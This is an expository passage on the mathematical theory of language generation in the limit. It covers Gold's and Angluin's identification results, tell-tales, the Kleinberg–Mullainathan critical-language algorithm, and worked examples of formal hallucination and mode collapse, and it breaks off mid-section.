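# Hallucination and coverage in the theory of language generation

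## Languages, generators, hallucination and mode collapse as the theory defines them

Language generation in the limit is a mathematical model of learning to produce text from examples. A generator, meaning any rule that turns examples into output, receives valid strings from an unknown language one at a time. After some finite number of examples, every string it outputs must be valid and new. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed the model in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). They adapted it from an older model, developed by E. Mark Gold in the 1960s and Dana Angluin around 1980, in which the learner has to name the language instead of producing strings from it.

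The model leaves out neural networks, training runs and the statistics of text. This abstraction turns two common complaints about chatbots, that they make things up and that they keep producing the same few things, into exact questions about sets of strings, some of which mathematicians can settle by proof. The organisers of Stanford's *Language Generation Day* (2026), a workshop on the subject, described the field as growing, with extensions to stronger kinds of generation and to contaminated data.

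### Languages and collections

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, so a word, a sentence and a whole book each count as one string. A language is a set of strings, and the target language, written K, is the set of all valid outputs. What "valid" means depends on the application. K might hold the grammatical sentences of English or the programs that compile. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats K as the facts of the world, so every string in K is correct and any other string is unambiguously wrong. The proofs don't depend on how K is interpreted. The strings over a finite alphabet can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any other countable set can replace them. Most worked examples use the integers, so a "string" is an integer and a "language" is a set of integers.

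K is unknown, but it belongs to a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which may be infinite. The list could contain all the regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise) or all the context-free languages (a larger class, which covers most of the grammar of programming languages). For any string w and index i, the generator can check whether w is in Lᵢ, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a membership query. It cannot make such a query about K itself because it is not given K's position on the list.

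Every language in the collection must be infinite, because a generator has to keep producing valid, unseen strings forever. If K had only fifty strings, the examples would eventually include all fifty, and no output could be both valid and new. Gold and Angluin did not need this assumption because they studied the task of identifying the language, which makes sense for finite languages too.

### The game

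Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the learning process as a game between the generator and an adversary.

1. The adversary picks K from the collection and does not reveal it.
2. The adversary presents an enumeration of K, an endless sequence of strings from K in which every string of K appears at least once. Repeats may occur. Strings from outside K may not.
3. At each step t the generator receives the next string. Write Sₜ for the set of all strings shown up to then.
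4. The generator outputs a string aₜ.
5. The generator succeeds if there is some finite step t* such that, at every step from t* onward, aₜ lies in K ∖ Sₜ, the part of K that the examples have not yet shown.

A generator generates in the limit from a collection if it succeeds for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K. Saying that it succeeds against an adversary who chooses K and the enumeration means the same thing. The adversary can delay a particular string of K for a million steps but must eventually list it. Kalavasis and colleagues also study a milder version, in which the examples are independent random draws from a probability distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of K.

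The guarantee is limited because the step t* can depend on K and on the order of the examples, and there is no signal when it is reached. A generator still meets the guarantee if it outputs invalid strings for its first billion steps and only valid strings after that.

The generator also never sees an invalid string labelled as invalid, and it never learns whether its own outputs were valid. Both restrictions come from Gold and Angluin, who studied what a learner can infer purely from examples of correct usage. If an example falls outside a candidate Lᵢ, then Lᵢ cannot be K, but no example will ever contradict a candidate that contains all of K and other strings besides. A generator that settles on such a candidate may therefore produce invalid strings forever.

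### The threshold family

The threshold family is a simple collection of languages that illustrates most of the main issues. It consists of the set of all integers, ℤ, and, for every integer i, the set Lᵢ = {i, i+1, i+2, …}. For example, L₃ is {3, 4, 5, …} and L₋₂ is {−2, −1, 0, 1, …}. One can list the whole collection as ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₋₁, L₂, L₋₂, …. The languages are nested, so L₃ is contained in L₂, L₂ in L₁, and all of them in ℤ. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) use the family to introduce the game in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) use it in a proof in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, with the sign of the index reversed.

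Suppose that K is L₃ and that the enumeration begins 7, 5, 12, 3. After the 7, the remaining candidates are ℤ and every Lᵢ with i at most 7. All of them contain 8, so 8 is a safe output. The 5 eliminates L₆ and L₇, and the 3 eliminates L₄ and L₅. No later example can eliminate any more candidates, because 3 is the smallest element of K. L₂, L₋₁₀₀ and ℤ therefore continue to fit the examples as well as L₃ does.

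Valid generation is still easy here. The rule "output the largest integer seen so far, plus one" gives a valid output at every step for any K in the family, and it does not need to identify K.

### One string, a set of strings, or the name of a language

In the original game the generator outputs one string at a time. A single string covers almost none of K, which makes it awkward to ask how much of K the generator can produce. Later papers therefore let the generator output a set of strings at each step, which may be infinite, and the output is valid only if the entire set lies inside K ∖ Sₜ. Kalavasis and colleagues motivate the change by noting that people stop training a real model at some finite point and then draw many responses from it. In their random-draw version the generator is a probability distribution, and the set is its support, the strings it gives non-zero probability.

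Charikar and Pabbaraju define a similar object differently. At each step, their algorithm produces a generator, which is an endless list of strings. Normally only the first string matters. If the examples stop, the generator enters what they call "generate-only mode" and outputs the rest of the list, which they examine for coverage.

A generator can output either strings or an index, which names a candidate language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, call the first element-based generation and the second index-based generation. An index-based generator succeeds if, from some step on, the language it names is contained in K. The older problem of identification is much harder because it requires the named language to equal K. A generator that succeeds at index-based generation can also succeed at element-based generation, since any unseen string from the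 named language is valid. Kleinberg and Wei compare element-based generation to the strings a user of a language model sees, and index-based generation to the internal representation from which the model produces them.

If the examples so far from a language in the threshold family are 7 and 5, the three kinds of output might be the string 8, the set {6, 8, 9, 10, …} and the name L₅.

This choice affects what "coverage" can mean. With a set, coverage can be measured as how much of K the generator could produce if its examples stopped now. With single strings, it has to be measured over everything the generator outputs in its infinite run, as Kleinberg and Wei do. A generator may do badly on one measure and well on the other.

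### Validity, novelty and breadth

Validity, which many of the papers call consistency, requires that from some finite step on, every output lies in K and does not repeat an example. Without the second condition, called novelty, the generator could repeat the latest example forever and never be wrong. Novelty allows the generator to repeat its own earlier outputs, though Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a small change to their method makes every output different.

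In the random-draw version, Kalavasis and colleagues turn validity into an error probability. For a generator Gₙ that has seen a random sample S of n examples, the error is

Pr[ supp(Gₙ) ⊄ K ∖ S ],

the probability that at least one string which Gₙ can output is invalid or already seen. The generator is consistent if this tends to zero as n grows. A single bad string in the support is enough to count as an error, however small its probability.

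Breadth is the opposite requirement. In its strictest form, the generator's set must contain all of K ∖ S. Together, the two requirements mean the set must equal K ∖ S. Later papers relax this in several ways.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. The novelty rule excludes this model, because the sentence belongs to K and must eventually appear among the examples, after which repeating it counts as a failure. But the rule allows similar generators. Let K be ℤ, and take the threshold generator, which always outputs the largest integer seen plus one. If the first example is 7, it will never output 6, 0 or any negative number. Its outputs are always valid, but it misses infinitely many elements of K.

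If breadth is the only requirement, a generator can meet it by outputting every string that has not yet appeared, because this set contains all of K ∖ S for any K. On the threshold family with K = L₃, the set also contains the invalid strings 2, 1, 0, −1 and so on without end, and they stay in it permanently because no example rules them out.

### Where "mode collapse" comes from

The theory's term for a severe lack of breadth, mode collapse, comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing neural networks: a generator that turns random inputs into outputs such as pictures, and a discriminator that scores how likely each picture is to be real. Real data usually has several peaks of probability, which statisticians call modes. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that output samples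 from only a few of these modes. To explain why the competition pushes generators this way, it proves that against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by mapping every input to whichever output the discriminator rates most likely to be real. In practice the discriminator keeps learning. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the generator putting all its output on one mode until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switching to another, and never covering them all.

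Kalavasis and colleagues connect mode collapse to the theory through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. If P is the true distribution and G the generator's, KL(P‖G) is the average of log(P(x)/G(x)) over draws from P. It is infinite if P can produce a string that G cannot, which is a failure of breadth. The reverse divergence, KL(G‖P), is infinite if G can produce a string that P cannot, which is a failure of validity.

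The theory's definition of mode collapse depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how often they occur. A model that produces a certain valid sentence once in 10³⁰ attempts therefore covers that sentence, though most users would say that the model had collapsed. Kleinberg and Wei mention the worry that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are making everyone's prose sound alike, which is at least partly a complaint about frequency.

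### What counts as a hallucination

In this theory a hallucination is any output outside K. Everyday usage is both pickier and broader.

In a footnote, Kalavasis and colleagues exclude two kinds of error from their use of "hallucination": errors copied from training data, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and arithmetic mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3. They reserve the word for plausible falsehoods of unclear origin, such as a wrong birth date for Barack Obama. The formal definition does not make this distinction. Errors in the training data cannot arise in the basic game, since every example belongs to K; if "the Earth is flat" appears in the stream, it is valid by stipulation. Wrong sums count as hallucinations if K excludes them, and so does gibberish, which people would not ordinarily call a hallucination.

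In other respects the definition is permissive. It applies to each string separately, so a true sentence that answers a question the user didn't ask is valid, and so is a lucky guess. A chatbot that attributes to a document a claim the document does not contain has hallucinated in the ordinary sense, but this counts as hallucination in the theory only if the strings include the document along with the claim. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly restore context in an extension with prompts, where the output must begin with a given prompt and the whole string, prompt included, must belong to K. A generator that outputs one string per step also cannot say nothing, as a cautious person would.

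### The open question

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that valid generation is possible for every countable collection. Their algorithm draws its strings from candidate languages that may keep shrinking. Early on, these candidates can be too large, and the algorithm produces strings outside K, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later, the candidates can be subsets that cover less and less of K, which they compare to mode collapse. They asked whether any method that achieves validity has to give up breadth in this way. Later answers depend on how much of K a generator must cover to count as having breadth.

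The difficulty already arises in the threshold family. The rule "output all unseen integers above the smallest one seen" is exactly right when K = L₃ once 3 appears, but when K = ℤ it always leaves out infinitely many smaller integers. The rule "output all unseen integers" is exactly right when K = ℤ but always wrong when K is any Lᵢ. A generator with both validity and full breadth would eventually have to behave like the correct rule for every K and every order of examples, without ever being told that an output was wrong.

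## Identifying a language from examples: Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

If a generator could work out which candidate language is K, it could achieve breadth by outputting every unseen string of that candidate. Gold asked in 1967 when a learner can work this out from examples alone. According to *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the research that followed, he was partly motivated by the question of how children learn languages, though his results are purely theoretical.

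### Identification in the limit

The game is the same as for generation, except that at each step the learner names a candidate language. The learner identifies K in the limit if, after some finite step, it always names K. It identifies a collection in the limit if it does this for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K.

If a collection has only one language, the learner can name it from the start. Larger collections are harder because one rule has to work for every candidate, but such a rule exists even for some infinite collections. For example, Gold's model allows finite languages, and a learner can identify the collection of all finite languages by always naming the set of strings it has seen so far. After finitely many steps, every string of K has appeared and the guess stops changing.

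Without ℤ, the threshold family is also easy to identify. The learner guesses Lₘ, where m is the smallest integer seen so far. This guess is correct from the moment the smallest element of K appears. If K can also be ℤ, no rule identifies every language in the family.

### The adversary's strategy on the threshold family

Suppose some learner identifies every language in the full threshold family. The adversary can use the learner's rule to construct an enumeration on which the learner fails.

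1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3, … until the learner names L₀ = {0, 1, 2, …}. The learner must do this eventually, because if the adversary continued forever, the stream would be an enumeration of L₀. Say that it names L₀ on seeing 41.
2. The adversary shows −1, then 42, 43, 44, … until the learner names L₋₁. Again the learner must do this eventually. Every number so far belongs to L₋₁, and continuing forever would enumerate L₋₁.
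3. The adversary shows −2, then carries on upward from where it stopped until the learner names L₋₂, and so on.

Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so there are infinitely many stages. Each one adds the next negative integer and at least one new positive integer, so the full stream is an enumeration of ℤ. On this stream the learner names L₀, then L₋₁, then L₋₂, and so on, none of which is ℤ. It is therefore wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies ℤ.

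The adversary can choose K = ℤ and plan the whole stream before the game begins, without changing K later, because the learner's rule fixes its answer to every possible sequence of examples. The learner could escape only if there were some stage at which it would never name L₋ₛ, however many examples from L₋ₛ it saw, but then it would fail when K is L₋ₛ.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give this argument for a larger collection, all infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, in one direction or both. They stress that it applies to any function from examples to guesses, even one no computer could calculate, so more computing power would not help. The result for the threshold family also extends to every collection that contains that family, because a learner that identified the larger collection would identify the smaller one too.

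### Regular and context-free languages

In Gold's own version, as Lange and colleagues report it, no learner can identify a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. A similar staged argument proves it. Let the infinite language be {w₁, w₂, w₃, …}. The adversary repeats w₁ until the learner names {w₁}, then repeats w₂ until the learner names {w₁, w₂}, and so on. The finished stream enumerates the infinite language, but the learner has named finite languages infinitely often.

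The regular languages include every finite language, since a machine with a fixed amount of memory can store a finite list, and also infinite languages, such as the set of all strings. By Gold's theorem, the class of regular languages is therefore unidentifiable, and so is the class of context-free languages, which contains it.

This proof relies heavily on finite languages, which the theory of generation excludes, but identification still fails without them. One example is the language of all strings that consist only of a's or only of b's. For every finite set F of strings of a's, F and all the strings of b's together form a smaller infinite regular language. The adversary can show more and more strings of both kinds, waiting each time until the learner names the smaller language that fits, just as it does with the thresholds.

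Johnson (2004) describes how Gold's theorem entered a debate about how children learn language. Because children seem to receive little correction, some cognitive scientists argue that they must have an innate, language-specific ability that stops them from settling on a language that is too large. Many treat the theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, although Johnson notes that views differ on what it shows. By itself, it shows that a learner limited to valid examples cannot identify the language for every collection of candidates and every order of presentation. A child may face a smaller collection or a more helpful order, and the proof does not determine whether a restriction on the candidates would have to be innate.

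### Tell-tales

The adversary succeeds on ℤ because any finite set of integers is also contained in some smaller candidate. Angluin turned this observation into a general test for whether a collection of languages can be identified from examples.

A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. In the threshold family, {3} is a tell-tale for L₃, because any Lⱼ that contains 3 has j at most 3 and therefore contains all of L₃. ℤ has no tell-tale, because for any finite set T of integers with smallest element m, Lₘ contains T and is a proper subset of ℤ.

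Once a tell-tale T for L has appeared, L is a safe guess. K may still be a different language, since larger candidates may contain the same strings, but K cannot be a proper subset of L. So if K is not L, it has some string outside L. The adversary must eventually show that string, and the learner will then know that L is wrong. Without a tell-tale, a learner that guesses L too early may never see any evidence against it.

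Leaving computation aside, Angluin's 1980 theorem is that a learner can identify a countable collection of languages in the limit if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale.

**If every language has a tell-tale, identification is possible.** Let Tᵢ be a tell-tale for Lᵢ. At each step the learner names the first Lᵢ on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Let L_z be the first copy of K on the list. After finitely many steps all of T_z has appeared, so L_z meets both requirements from then on. The learner can then go wrong only by naming one of the finitely many earlier candidates Lᵢ. If K has a string outside Lᵢ, that string eventually appears and rules out Lᵢ. Otherwise K is a proper subset of Lᵢ, so K cannot contain all of Tᵢ. This means Tᵢ never appears in full and the learner never names Lᵢ. From some step on, the learner therefore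 names L_z every time.

**If identification is possible, every language has a tell-tale.** If a learner identifies the collection, then for any language L in it, there is a finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner names L and keeps naming it no matter which further strings of L it sees. Otherwise, the adversary could build an enumeration of L on which the learner fails. It would show the first string of L, add strings of L until the learner named something else, show the second string of L, add strings until the learner was wrong again, and so on. Every string of L would appear, and the learner would be wrong infinitely often.

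Lange and colleagues call these sequences locking sequences and credit their discovery to Blum and Blum. Let T be the set of strings in a locking sequence for L. If some candidate L′ contained T and were a proper subset of L, the adversary could choose K = L′, present the locking sequence and then enumerate all of L′. These strings all belong to L, so the learner would name L forever and never identify L′. Since the learner does identify L′, no such candidate exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

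Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, restate the condition as a property of a topology, a structure that specifies which points count as near one another. Each language is a point, and each finite subset of it defines a basic neighbourhood, the set of all candidates that contain that subset. Every language has a tell-tale exactly when this space is T_D, meaning that each language L has a neighbourhood that excludes every candidate properly contained in L. In the threshold family, ℤ has no such neighbourhood, because each of its neighbourhoods also includes some Lₘ.

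### Finite collections

In a finite collection, every language L has a tell-tale. For each candidate that is a proper subset of L, pick one string of L that the candidate lacks. There are finitely many such candidates, so the chosen strings form a finite set, and none of these candidates contains all of it. If L has no proper subset among the candidates, any one of its strings will do. A learner can therefore identify every finite collection.

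Even so, there may be no fixed number of examples after which the learner's answer is sure to be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with just two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of all strings of even length. A learner can identify K by naming the even-length language until it sees a string of odd length, and then switching permanently to the language of all strings. But no learner is guaranteed to be right after a thousand different examples, because the adversary could show a thousand different strings of even length. If the learner then named the even-length language, K could be the language of all strings, and if it named the language of all strings, K could be the even-length language. The same argument works for any other number.

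The tell-tale construction for finite collections also works for an infinite collection if each string belongs to only finitely many candidates, a property called finite thickness. A tell-tale for L can consist of any string w in L and, for each of the finitely many smaller candidates that contain w, one string of L that the candidate lacks. Lange and colleagues describe an example of Angluin's in which patterns are sequences of letters and parts that may repeat. If a repeating part must occur at least once, every letter in the pattern uses up at least one letter of the string. A string of ten letters can then come only from patterns with at most ten letters, which define finitely many languages. The same argument works for any length, so the collection is identifiable. If a repeating part may also occur zero times, a string can come from patterns with any number of letters. Angluin proved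 that this second collection is unidentifiable when the alphabet has at least two letters.

### Existence and computability

The learner in the proof above checks whether a tell-tale has appeared, so it has to know what the tell-tale is. But a tell-tale can exist even if no algorithm can find it. Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore distinguish two versions of Angluin's condition. The first requires only that each language have a tell-tale, which is necessary for identification by an algorithm but not sufficient. The second also requires a procedure that can list the tell-tale of each language, and it is both necessary and sufficient. Charikar and Pabbaraju also use a weaker form of the condition to study breadth.

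The procedure doesn't have to signal when its list is complete. At step t, the learner uses whatever part of each tell-tale the procedure has produced within t units of computation. If that part is incomplete, the learner may name a language that is too large. But each tell-tale is finite, so the procedure eventually lists all of it, and the learner then drops the language if any of those strings are missing from the examples.

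Lange and colleagues use a collection that shows why stopping can be impossible. For each computer program, numbered k, it includes the infinite language Aₖ of all strings made of k a's followed by any number of b's. If program k halts after n steps when given its own number as input, the collection also includes the finite language of strings in Aₖ with at most n b's, and some smaller parts of Aₖ. A tell-tale for Aₖ must then contain a string with more than n b's. If the program never halts, any string of Aₖ is a tell-tale by itself.

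A procedure can list these tell-tales by starting with one string, running program k, and adding a longer string if the program halts. But no algorithm can produce a complete tell-tale and then stop, because it could be used to decide whether a program ever halts. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve. For example, if the longest string in the finished tell-tale had 500 b's, one could run program k for 500 steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would.

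Lange and colleagues call a learner conservative if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts the guess. A conservative learner that succeeds can never guess a language that strictly contains K, since no example from K would contradict that guess. A conservative learner can identify a collection when an algorithm can compute each tell-tale in full. The collection built from programs is identifiable, but no conservative algorithm identifies it. Some learners therefore have to guess languages that are too large before reaching the right one.

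If tell-tales exist but no procedure can list them, an algorithm can still succeed in a weaker sense. From some point on, all of its guesses describe K correctly, but it may keep switching between descriptions. Gold's original definition required the algorithm to settle on a single description. Lange and colleagues report that some collections are learnable only in the weaker sense.

### Valid and invalid examples together

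Gold called a stream of valid strings a text. He also studied informants, streams of every string over the alphabet, each labeled as belonging to K or not.

With an informant, the learner can name the first candidate on the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate before K differs from K on at least one string, and the learner rules it out when that string eventually appears with its label. Once all the wrong candidates before K are gone, the learner names K forever. The rule needs only membership queries, so it works for the regular and context-free languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju cite Gold's paper for the result that an informant makes identification possible for a large class of countable collections.

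On a text, the same rule fails whenever a candidate that properly contains K comes before K on the list, as ℤ does when K is L₃. An informant eventually includes the integer 2 with the label "invalid", which eliminates ℤ and every threshold language below L₃. Invalid examples could therefore also help a generator recover lost breadth. Even with them, there is no fixed number of examples by which the learner must have identified K. In the two-candidate example, the adversary can begin an informant with any number of valid even-length strings before it reveals whether an odd-length string belongs to K.

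## Generating only valid strings: the Kleinberg–Mullainathan algorithm

Identification is impossible for the regular languages and for most other large collections, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a single algorithm generates in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages.

The algorithm uses only the examples and membership queries. The theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the languages or how often each string occurs, but it does assume that the collection of candidate languages is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) drops this assumption and characterizes which collections, countable or not, allow generation in the limit.

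### Two simpler methods and why they fail

The most obvious method is to go through the list in order, outputting strings from L₁ until an example falls outside L₁, then strings from L₂ until an example falls outside L₂, and so on. K is L_z for some z, and all the examples come from K, so a generator that reaches L_z stays there and outputs only valid strings from then on.

However, the generator may never reach L_z, because an earlier candidate may properly contain K. This rule fails for identification for the same reason. In the threshold family, with ℤ first on the list and K = L₃, the generator never moves past ℤ. If it goes through the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … and outputs the first one that has not appeared as an example, it outputs 0, which is invalid, at every step.

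Reordering the list doesn't solve the problem. The method works if no candidate comes after one of its proper supersets, but then the generator ends up at K and so identifies it. An unidentifiable collection therefore has no such order. In the threshold family, ℤ would have to come after infinitely many thresholds, so it could have no position on the list.

A more cautious method is to output only strings that belong to every candidate that fits the examples. K is one of these candidates, so such strings are always valid. This works for the threshold family, where every remaining candidate contains the largest example plus one. But sometimes the remaining candidates have no unseen string in common. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a collection containing every language made of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, …, and a finite set of extra integers. If S is the set of examples so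 far and j is any integer outside S, the language made of S and all integers greater than j fits the examples but does not contain j. So no unseen integer is certain to be valid.

Generation from this collection is still possible. The generator takes the two largest examples, i < j, and outputs 2j − i, the next number at the same spacing. Once two examples are larger than every extra integer, i and j both belong to the progression, so 2j − i does as well. At every step, some candidate that fits the examples does not contain this output, but from some point on the output is always valid. Like this generator, the general algorithm has to output strings that are not yet certain to be valid.

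### Critical languages

If two candidates fit the examples and one is a subset of the other, generating from the smaller one is safer, because its strings belong to both. This suggests using the smallest candidate that fits, but there may not be one. For example, let the candidates be the sets {0, i, i+1, i+2, …} for i = 1, 2, 3, …. If the only example so far is 0, every candidate fits, and each one properly contains the next, so none is the smallest.

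Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each candidate only with those before it on the list. A candidate Lₙ is critical at step t if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. The first candidate that contains all the examples is always critical because no earlier candidate contains them.

Two facts about critical languages make the algorithm work.

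**K eventually becomes critical and stays critical.** Only finitely many candidates come before L_z = K. Those that contain all of K do not prevent K from being critical. Each of the others lacks some string of K, and the adversary must show that string after finitely many steps, which eliminates the candidate for good. Once all the candidates that lack part of K are eliminated, the earlier candidates that still fit all contain K, so K is critical at every later step.

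**Critical languages are nested.** If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are both critical and i < j, then Lᵢ is an earlier candidate that fits, so Lⱼ must be a subset of it. In list order, each critical language therefore contains the next.

At step t, the generator considers only the first t candidates on the list. It takes the last critical one and outputs the first unseen string in that candidate. If none of the first t candidates fits, it outputs an arbitrary string.

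From some step on, K is always critical and t is at least z, so K is among the generator's candidates. The last critical language is then either K or a later critical language, which must be a subset of K. The output therefore belongs to K, which proves the theorem for any generator able to apply this rule.

The proof does not identify which member of the chain is K, and Gold's theorem implies that the generator cannot do so in general. The generator only needs to be at K or further down the chain.

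### A run on the threshold family

List the family as ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₋₁, L₂, L₋₂, L₃, L₋₃, …, and order the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …. Let K be L₃, the seventh language in the list, and let the enumeration begin 7, 5, 12, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9.

| Step | Example | Candidate added | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | ℤ | ℤ | 0 | no |
| 2 | 5 | L₀ | L₀ | 0 | no |
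| 3 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 | no |
| 4 | 3 | L₋₁ | L₁ | 1 | no |
| 5 | 4 | L₂ | L₂ | 2 | no |
| 6 | 6 | L₋₂ | L₂ | 2 | no |
| 7 | 8 | L₃ | L₃ | 9 | yes |
| 8 | 9 | L₋₃ | L₃ | 10 | yes |

At step 4, L₋₁ fits the examples but is not critical, because it is not a subset of L₀, which also fits. The same is true of every other threshold with a negative index. L₄ joins at step 9, but the example 3 has already ruled it out. The last critical language therefore remains L₃, and every output from step 7 onward is valid. The six invalid outputs occur only because K is seventh on the list, so the number of early errors depends on the list.

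Suppose instead that the adversary holds back 3 and 4 until step 100, so 5 is the smallest example until then. L₄ becomes the last critical language at step 9, and L₅ at step 11. Both are proper subsets of L₃, so the outputs remain valid. When 3 appears, it eliminates both, and the generator returns to L₃.

### Membership queries are enough

To apply the rule, the generator must determine whether one infinite language is a subset of another. No finite number of membership queries can confirm this in general, and for context-free languages no algorithm can always decide it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing only finite portions of the languages.

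Let u₁, u₂, u₃, … be a list of all possible strings. A candidate is m-critical if it fits the examples and each of its strings among the first m also belongs to every earlier candidate that fits. Comparing two candidates in this way takes at most 2m queries. At step t, the algorithm does the following.

1. It starts with m at least as large as the number of every example so far, and no smaller than the value at which the previous step ended.
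2. It raises m by one and uses membership queries to find which of u₁, …, u_m belong to each of the first t candidates.
3. It finds the last m-critical language among those candidates.
4. If that language contains an unseen string among u₁, …, u_m, it outputs the first one. If not, it returns to step 2.

This search always ends. As m increases, a candidate can stop being m-critical but can never become m-critical. The position of the last m-critical language can therefore only move toward the start of the list, at most t − 1 times. After the last move, the algorithm searches a single infinite language, which must contain an unseen string.

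Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the algorithm with an input whose first five strings are u₂, u₅, u₈, u₁₀ and u₁₂. At step 5, the algorithm starts with L₅, whose strings up to u₁₂ all belong to L₂ and L₃. When m reaches 14, it finds that L₅ contains u₁₄ and L₃ does not. L₅ is then no longer m-critical, so the algorithm goes back to L₃ and outputs u₁₅.

The proof of validity barely changes. Once K is critical, it is also m-critical for every m. Once t is also at least z, the last m-critical language is K or comes after K, so its strings among the first m all belong to K, and the output is one of these. The chosen language may contain strings outside K further along the numbering, but the output is not one of them.

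In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) wrote both versions of the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They used AI tools and then audited the result themselves. The version that compares whole languages takes about 330 lines on top of shared definitions, and assumes only that the candidates form a list and that each one is infinite. The second version adds membership queries and replaces each comparison with a finite calculation.

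### Prompts

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a setting where the adversary supplies a prompt with each example. They first allow only robust prompts, which begin arbitrarily long strings in every candidate. The algorithm works as before, except that it searches until it finds an unseen string that begins with the prompt, and it succeeds even if no example has begun that way. They also consider prompts that need only have an unseen continuation in K. Here the last critical language might be a small subset of K in which no string begins with the prompt, so the algorithm uses the last critical language that does have a suitable string. This requires telling when a candidate has no such string, which a search by membership queries alone can't establish. For context-free languages, a standard procedure can decide this, so the algorithm needs no extra power.

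### How the algorithm loses breadth

In the run above, the algorithm eventually settled on K itself. This happens whenever K has a tell-tale, because once the tell-tale has appeared, no critical language after K can be smaller than K. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that on an identifiable collection, the version that compares whole languages achieves both validity and full breadth without knowing any of the tell-tales.

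If K has no tell-tale, the algorithm may never settle on one language. Suppose the list is the same, K = ℤ, and the enumeration is 0, 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5, −2, 6, 7, −3, …. After the first step, the last critical language is always the threshold that starts at the smallest example so far (L₀, then L₋₁, then L₋₂, and so on), never ℤ. The adversary shows every negative integer before the algorithm can output it, so all the outputs are positive integers, which are valid from the start but miss half of K.

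The loss can be much worse. Let K be the set of all positive integers, and suppose it is first on the list. After it come the languages M₁, M₂, M₃, …, where Mₛ consists of 1, …, s and all multiples of 2ˢ. For example, M₃ is {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24, …}. The adversary shows each number twice, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ….

| Steps | Number shown | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
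| 1 | 1 | K | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | M₁ = {1, 2, 4, 6, …} | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | M₂ = {1, 2, 4, 8, 12, …} | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | M₃ = {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, …} | 8 |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | M₄ = {1, 2, 3, 4, 16, …} | 16 |

The pattern continues forever. Suppose s is at least 3 and the adversary has just shown s for the first or second time, so the examples are 1, …, s.

- M₁ no longer fits, because it lacks 3. For j from 2 to s − 1, Mⱼ lacks j + 1, which is too small to be a multiple of 2ʲ, so none of these languages fits either.
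- Mₛ fits. It has position s + 1 on the list, and the algorithm has already reached that position. The only earlier candidate that fits is K, which contains Mₛ, so Mₛ is critical.
- Every later candidate contains s + 1, which Mₛ lacks, so no later candidate is critical.

The algorithm therefore draws from Mₛ, whose first unseen element is 2ˢ. Every output is valid, but all of them are powers of two. Only 20 of the first million positive integers are powers of two, and the share tends to zero as the range grows. Mₛ also becomes sparser as s grows. It contains about one in every 2ˢ positive integers, which is about one in a trillion when s = 40.

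The repeats give the algorithm time to reach Mₛ before the next number eliminates it. If the adversary showed 1, 2, 3, … once each, every Mₛ from M₂ onward would already be eliminated when the algorithm reached it. From step 3 on, the last critical language would be K, and the algorithm would always output the next integer. So with the same list and the same K, the algorithm can cover almost all of K or almost none of it, depending on the order and timing of the examples.

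In the rule as stated, the generator may repeat its own outputs. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for a version that never repeats itself. Each language consists of 1, …, i together with every integer from 2ⁱ upward, so the language for i = 1 is K, all the positive integers. The adversary shows each number once, and at step t the algorithm outputs 2ᵗ. Every candidate misses only finitely many elements of K, so if the examples stopped at any step, the algorithm could go on to produce nearly all of K. Its breadth is nearly complete by that measure. Over the infinite run, however, it produces only powers of two, so its breadth is close to zero when judged by what it does produce.

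### Why the algorithm cannot stop retreating

The algorithm keeps moving down the list because it can recover from a candidate that is too small once an example falls outside it, but it cannot recover from one that is too large.

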